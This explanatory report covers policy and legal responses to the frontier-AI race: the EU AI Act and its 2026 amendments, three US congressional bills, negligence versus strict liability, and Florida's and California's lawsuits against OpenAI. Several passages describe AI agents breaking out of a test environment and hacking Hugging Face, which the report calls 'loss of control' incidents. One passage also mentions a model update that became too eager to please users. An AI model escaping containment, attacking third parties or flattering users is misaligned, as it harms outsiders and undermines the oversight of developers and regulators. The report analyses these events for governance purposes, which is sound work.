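Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter asking that the Commission be ready to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, joined them. They also object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, Uuk reports. Verification seems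 the more important request for the race, because a careful company gains little from a rule that its rival can satisfy with an inaccurate form.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU softened parts of the AI Act in 2026 through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It moved the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 (Raposo 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). High-risk systems built into regulated products got an extra year, until August 2028. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, the Omnibus also added a ban, effective December 2026, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent.

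The package did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over those models began on schedule. The delay therefore helps companies that sell AI for hiring or medical devices much more than it helps companies racing to build frontier models.

### Ways around the European rules

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters elsewhere. It can, however, delay releasing its model in the EU or decide not to release it there. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold some models from the EU because of unpredictable regulation, though that dispute was largely about data protection.

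A company that holds a model back from Europe gives up customers there, possibly to a rival that has done the required work. It also saves less work than it might seem, because a safety test done for Europe doesn't have to be repeated for the United States. But a company that expects a few months' lead to matter enormously could still release at home first and test for Europe afterwards, in which case the Act would do more to protect Europeans than to slow the race.

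The Act is harder to apply to models that never leave the company. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, the duties on systemic risk cover a model's whole life, from the start of its main training run. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe must therefore consider risk early, but its duties are much less clear for a model it keeps in-house to speed up its own research.

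*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the two summer incidents, since both happened during testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The Commission's case would be easier for any model that was already on sale, because the company would then have owed all the duties for it. If the exemption covers all internal testing, the Act would not apply at the stage when both break-ins happened.

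### Does the Act hold back European companies?

Many European businesses think the Act puts them at a disadvantage. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause key parts of it for two years, including the rules on general-purpose models and high-risk uses. Raposo also argues that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes, although her main concern is high-risk systems.

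A related objection is that the rules entrench large companies. A team of lawyers and safety testers costs OpenAI a tiny share of its revenue but could take up much of a young rival's budget. If the rules drove out challengers, fewer companies would be racing, which might make the race safer, but customers would have less choice and a few companies would have more power.

The main reply is that the expensive duties apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a company that can pay for that much computing can usually pay for some testing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that adapts someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most European companies buy or adapt models, so they benefit when suppliers have to explain what their models can do. The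 open letter to EU leaders goes further and argues that full enforcement would help European companies.

This reply is convincing for a firm that builds an app but less so for Mistral, which has to compete with much richer American developers under the same rules. It will also weaken as computing gets cheaper and more small developers cross the threshold, unless the Commission raises the threshold, as the Act allows.

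### Three bills in Congress

A federal law could affect the race more than the AI Act does, because US companies can delay a release in Europe but can hardly stay out of the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
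|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Tests against government safety standards, also before internal use |
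| Who could block a model | The federal government | The federal government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Rep. Lori Trahan wrote the July version with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that it covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis posted on a web forum. That version would have overridden state laws in three areas. The new one would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says they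 are still talking.

A FRONTIER regulator could stop a dangerous model, but without binding standards a company could hardly know beforehand what counted as too dangerous. In a September letter to senators, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signatories including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked for mandatory government standards, which the revised bill lacks. They argued that companies cannot be trusted to write their own.

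The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before every release of an advanced model. In the two-company example, a company could no longer win customers by skipping the tests, because it could not sell its model until the model passed them. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that only legislation could require independent monitoring of every company.

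The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of the companies' internal work. Government evaluators would test a model before a company's own staff could use it, which would cover much of what remains uncertain in Europe. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The draft also includes civil penalties and would make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions.

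Its biggest weakness is that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately.

### Can a regulator tell which models are safe?

A regulator with the power to block models needs reliable tests to use it well. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework relied on evaluations and audits whose methods "do not yet exist", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The three bills would face much the same problem. Without reliable tests, a regulator might approve nearly everything, or hold models back for reasons it could not defend in court. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay therefore seems a little more reasonable, since developing the tests will take time, but companies will release many models in the meantime.

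Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more pessimistic and argues against requiring a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors would approve such models anyway, and the companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval". Blocking releases would also do nothing about dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a company's research.

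This is a serious objection to the MONITOR Act if approval is its only real safeguard. It applies less to the SAFE AI Act, whose limits on growth could slow development before anyone has to decide whether a finished model is safe. The objection also doesn't show that having no approval would be better, because a test that catches only some dangerous models still reduces the reward for hurrying, provided officials don't treat a pass as proof of safety.

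### China and the White House

Bessent's warning that China won't pause is the most common argument against this kind of regulation. Amodei, who supports binding legislation, also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

How much a rule helps China depends on what the rule delays. Suppose a review holds up each release by 30 days while the company continues to work on its next model. Customers get every model a month late, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next, and the company's research need not slow down. The SAFE AI Act's limit on the growth of capabilities, by contrast, is meant to slow the research itself, so the China argument is much stronger against that limit than against testing before release.

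The United States might keep some of its lead even if its research slowed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and could also steal models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy, though they also do original work. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

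The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that week that the White House was skeptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies.

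In practice the administration has become stricter than this sounds. Its task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize how the administration already handles releases. If so, a statute would mainly add permanence. A company deciding whether to spend money on safety needs to know that its rivals will face the same demand next year, and a president can drop an informal demand at any time.

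None of the three bills is likely to become law in its present form. The SAFE AI Act is a draft that its sponsors have not yet introduced, and any bill already introduced, such as the MONITOR Act, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each. Maloy is the only Republican sponsoring any of the three bills.

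## Liability for harm caused by AI: negligence, strict liability and the first state lawsuits

People harmed by an AI model can already sue under tort law, without waiting for Congress to pass one of those bills. Tort law makes people and companies pay for certain harms they cause. Whether the threat of a lawsuit slows a company down depends on what the victim has to prove and how much the company could actually end up paying.

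### Negligence and the price of care

Under negligence, the usual rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his test, a company must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss.

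Suppose a month of extra testing costs $20 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 2%. The testing prevents $30 million of expected harm, so a company that skips it is negligent. If the testing cost $40 million, skipping it would be reasonable, and the victims of an accident would receive no compensation.

In a race, the delay also costs sales. If $50 million of business would go to a rival during the extra month, the company will argue that the precaution costs $70 million. Most of that $50 million is a transfer to the rival rather than a loss to society, so a court should largely ignore it. But customers also lose something when they wait a month for a better product, and a jury has no easy way to separate their loss from the transfer.

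Courts also look at what other companies do. A company cannot win just by showing that its rivals are equally careless. In 1932, Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most tugs lacked them too. But common practice is still persuasive evidence. If every frontier developer tests for a week, a victim will struggle to find an expert who can say that a reasonable developer tests for three months.

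The victim usually has to name a precaution the company should have taken and show that it would probably have prevented the harm. That was easy with radios, which anyone could buy, and it is fairly easy with a better-sealed test environment. It is much harder with a training method that would stop a model from trying to break out at all, because nobody has shown that such a method works. Negligence therefore gives companies little reason to look for safeguards that don't exist yet.

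### What strict liability adds

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. In the example, the extra testing still leaves a 2% chance of a $1 billion accident, which is an expected loss of $20 million. A careful company would not have to pay for that accident under negligence, but it would under strict liability. If it expected to earn only $15 million from the model, it would do better not to release the model.

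Companies usually expect frontier models to earn far more than that, so strict liability might not prevent many releases. It could still change smaller decisions, such as whether to release a month early or switch on a risky feature. It also rewards a company for inventing a safeguard that no court would have known to require.

Strict liability can discourage useful products. An AI company collects only part of the benefit its models bring, because customers often gain more than they pay. If it must pay for all the harm, it will hold back some models that would do more good than harm. This is less worrying where competition already pushes companies to release too early, but losing something like a good medical model could be serious.

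American courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to defective products. In product cases, strict liability differs less from negligence than its name suggests, because victims of a bad design often have to show that a safer design was feasible.

### Three proposals for frontier AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants courts to treat the training and release of frontier models as an unusually dangerous activity. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it. He would therefore add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a company caused a smaller harm but risked a much worse one. He also supports compulsory insurance.

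Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. It also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company faces an extra expected cost of $1 billion and has a reason to fix the flaw.

One obstacle is that someone has to estimate the probability, which is 1 in 10,000 in the example. If the court put it at one in a million, the right punitive award would be $100 million. US law is another obstacle, because courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also said that awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Judges have sometimes counted harm that could have happened but didn't, which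 would help, but Weil's idea still stretches existing rules a long way.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes rules for AI developers that draw on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability would be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not, for example, a business that used its model. Liability would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance for it.

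Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap on liability is less of a concession to the industry than it seems. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could afford and have insurers supply the money. He suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion would only make companies do less, without making them more careful. In a race, however, outsiders may need companies to do less, so the cap gives up part of what distinguishes strict liability from negligence.

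Insurance is the more attractive part of the plan. Trout expects the most successful developers to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and compulsory insurance would make them pay premiums based on an insurer's estimate instead of their own. Insurers would also have reason to inspect companies and press for stricter rules, as they do in nuclear power. When a utility ignored safety warnings from a nuclear industry body, the body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job. But nuclear utilities have mostly served separate territories, so they lost few customers by sharing safety lessons, whereas AI companies would be sharing them with direct rivals.

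In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes that the government authorize and oversee several private governance bodies, each with its own approach. A developer that chose to join one and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models, but would still have to obey civil rights and consumer protection laws.

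This would reward a company for taking care while the race is under way. However, the protection's value depends on the lawsuits it prevents, so companies will have little reason to join if courts decide that developers aren't responsible for misuse anyway. Private overseers might also compete for clients by being lenient, a danger Ball recognizes and tries to guard against.

### Four ways liability can fail

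The judgment-proof problem grows with the size of the disaster. A company with $50 billion could pay for only 5% of $1 trillion in harm. Weil would make companies pay for the large risk in smaller cases, where they can afford the damages. Trout would add insurers' money and have the government cover risks that nobody can insure. Trout's figure of $200 billion may need updating, since investors valued OpenAI at over $850 billion by June 2026, but that value is not cash and much of it would vanish after a catastrophe. Under Ball's scheme, overseers can demand precautions from a company regardless of its assets, but companies with little to lose in court also gain the least from joining.

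Companies avoid liability for other harms because nobody can trace them. If victims win in only one case out of four, damages have to be four times the harm to deter a company fully. Punitive damages could make up the difference if victims can trace at least some cases. Under exclusive liability, victims don't have to work out which company in a chain was at fault, but they still have to show which model was involved. Ball's scheme has an advantage here because overseers could require companies to monitor how people use their models and keep records.

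The proposals differ more on misuse. Courts are often reluctant to make a company pay for somebody else's crime, especially one it could not have foreseen. Trout would make the developer pay for covered disasters, which it is usually better placed than the victim to prevent. Under Ball's plan, somebody injured by a criminal who used a participating company's model might be able to sue only the criminal, and most criminals couldn't pay. That is a serious drawback, justified only if the plan's oversight prevents more harm than the lawsuits would have.

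Lawsuits are also slow. If a company's managers discount future money by 20% a year, damages of $100 million in five years matter to them about as much as $40 million today. Managers who think the race will be over by then may ignore the damages. Compulsory insurance makes companies pay earlier, because premiums are due before anything goes wrong. But it slows a company down only if the insurer charges more for hurrying, and an insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one will charge both the same.

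### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026. Its ten claims include negligence, strict liability for defective design and failure to warn users, deceptive trade practices, and public nuisance, which broadly means unreasonable interference with the public's health, safety or comfort. The state links ChatGPT to harms including suicides and a fatal shooting at Florida State University. Attorney General James Uthmeier said OpenAI had "chosen the AI race over the safety and security of our kids", WFSU (2026) reported.

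In its negligence claim, Florida is unusually direct about racing and blames an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race". According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI learned in early 2024 that Google was about to release a model, and moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before. The complaint alleges that OpenAI then tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months, and that Altman overruled safety staff who asked for more time.

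If this is true, the court can consider a precaution OpenAI already knew how to take, which was to test the model for longer. Florida says the company's own safety framework called for extensive evaluation. But the state also has to show that more testing would have prevented the harm. It cites OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o had become too eager to please users. That admission concerned an April 2025 update, almost a year after the launch, so longer tests in 2024 might not have found the problem.

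The strict liability claims depend on whether ChatGPT is a product. Florida says it is, and that its design is defective because ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, and a safer chatbot was feasible. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT isn't a product when it asked a federal court to dismiss three separate suits over the university shooting. It also argued that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. That second argument is plausible for facts anyone can look up, but weaker if the chatbot encouraged a user or helped with a plan.

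Florida is seeking damages, court orders and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer law. A court that counted one violation for each of a million users could in theory impose $10 billion in penalties, far more than a fine under SB 53. So far, the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). In September a federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

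On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It also wants to keep minors off ChatGPT. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, the state argued that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government "to tie them to the mast". Those leaders wanted a rule for every company, whereas an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to take its customers. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request, and it has not decided whether Florida's allegations are true.

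### California's case over the Hugging Face break-in

California sued on 16 November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, including those that don't hurt a competitor. Both claims rest on laws that also apply to other businesses, whereas SB 53 had not even required a report on the break-in.

California alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state blames a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, adds that the public shouldn't have to bear the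 cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments", which is the economists' argument about harm to outsiders.

OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting misbehaving agents. These improvements matter for what a judge should order now. The point about other labs is a weaker defense because a whole industry can be careless at once, which is why the tugboat owners lost.

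A public nuisance claim is useful to California because the state doesn't have to wait for a catastrophe before suing. A judge can order a company to end a danger to the public without first adding up each victim's losses. But the known victim here was another company, and California has to show that the danger reached the wider public. California says OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure at risk. Attorney General Rob Bonta also called the break-in one of 80 known "loss of control" incidents, but the news report that Bot Mutiny summarizes doesn't describe the others.

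Earlier nuisance cases have had mixed results. Local governments in California won a case against makers of lead paint, which ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a judgment against an opioid maker in 2021 because it thought the state had extended nuisance law too far. Judges may have similar doubts about using nuisance law to supervise AI research.

California is seeking civil penalties and an order changing how OpenAI works. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, Boone reports. This last remedy directly targets the incentive to race, because a company gains nothing by hurrying if a court reliably takes the extra profit away. But the state would have to prove how much of OpenAI's profit came from hurrying, which would be very hard for a model still in testing.

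The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public material and redacted documents. If the case proceeds, a judge could order the company to hand over more, and other companies might then learn what a court considers reasonable. The case is at an early stage, and no judge has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

### Bills in Congress and product liability in Europe

New legislation could settle some of these arguments in advance. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause covers some unintended actions against third parties, so it would suit a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim never agreed to take part in a test.

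Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill is closer to ordinary product law. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims and government lawyers sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. OpenAI could no longer argue in those cases that ChatGPT isn't a product, but plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January like the others.

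The EU tried to make negligence easier to prove. Its proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

A revised Product Liability Directive is still due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove that the company was careless, only that a defective product caused their harm. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, the causal link or both.

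The directive does much less about the most dangerous parts of the race. It lets only individuals claim compensation, for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim under it. It also doesn't cover a model that breaks out during internal testing, before anyone has put it on the market. Unless a country chooses otherwise, a company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That exception could be large for frontier models, because their developers are often the first to see what they can do.
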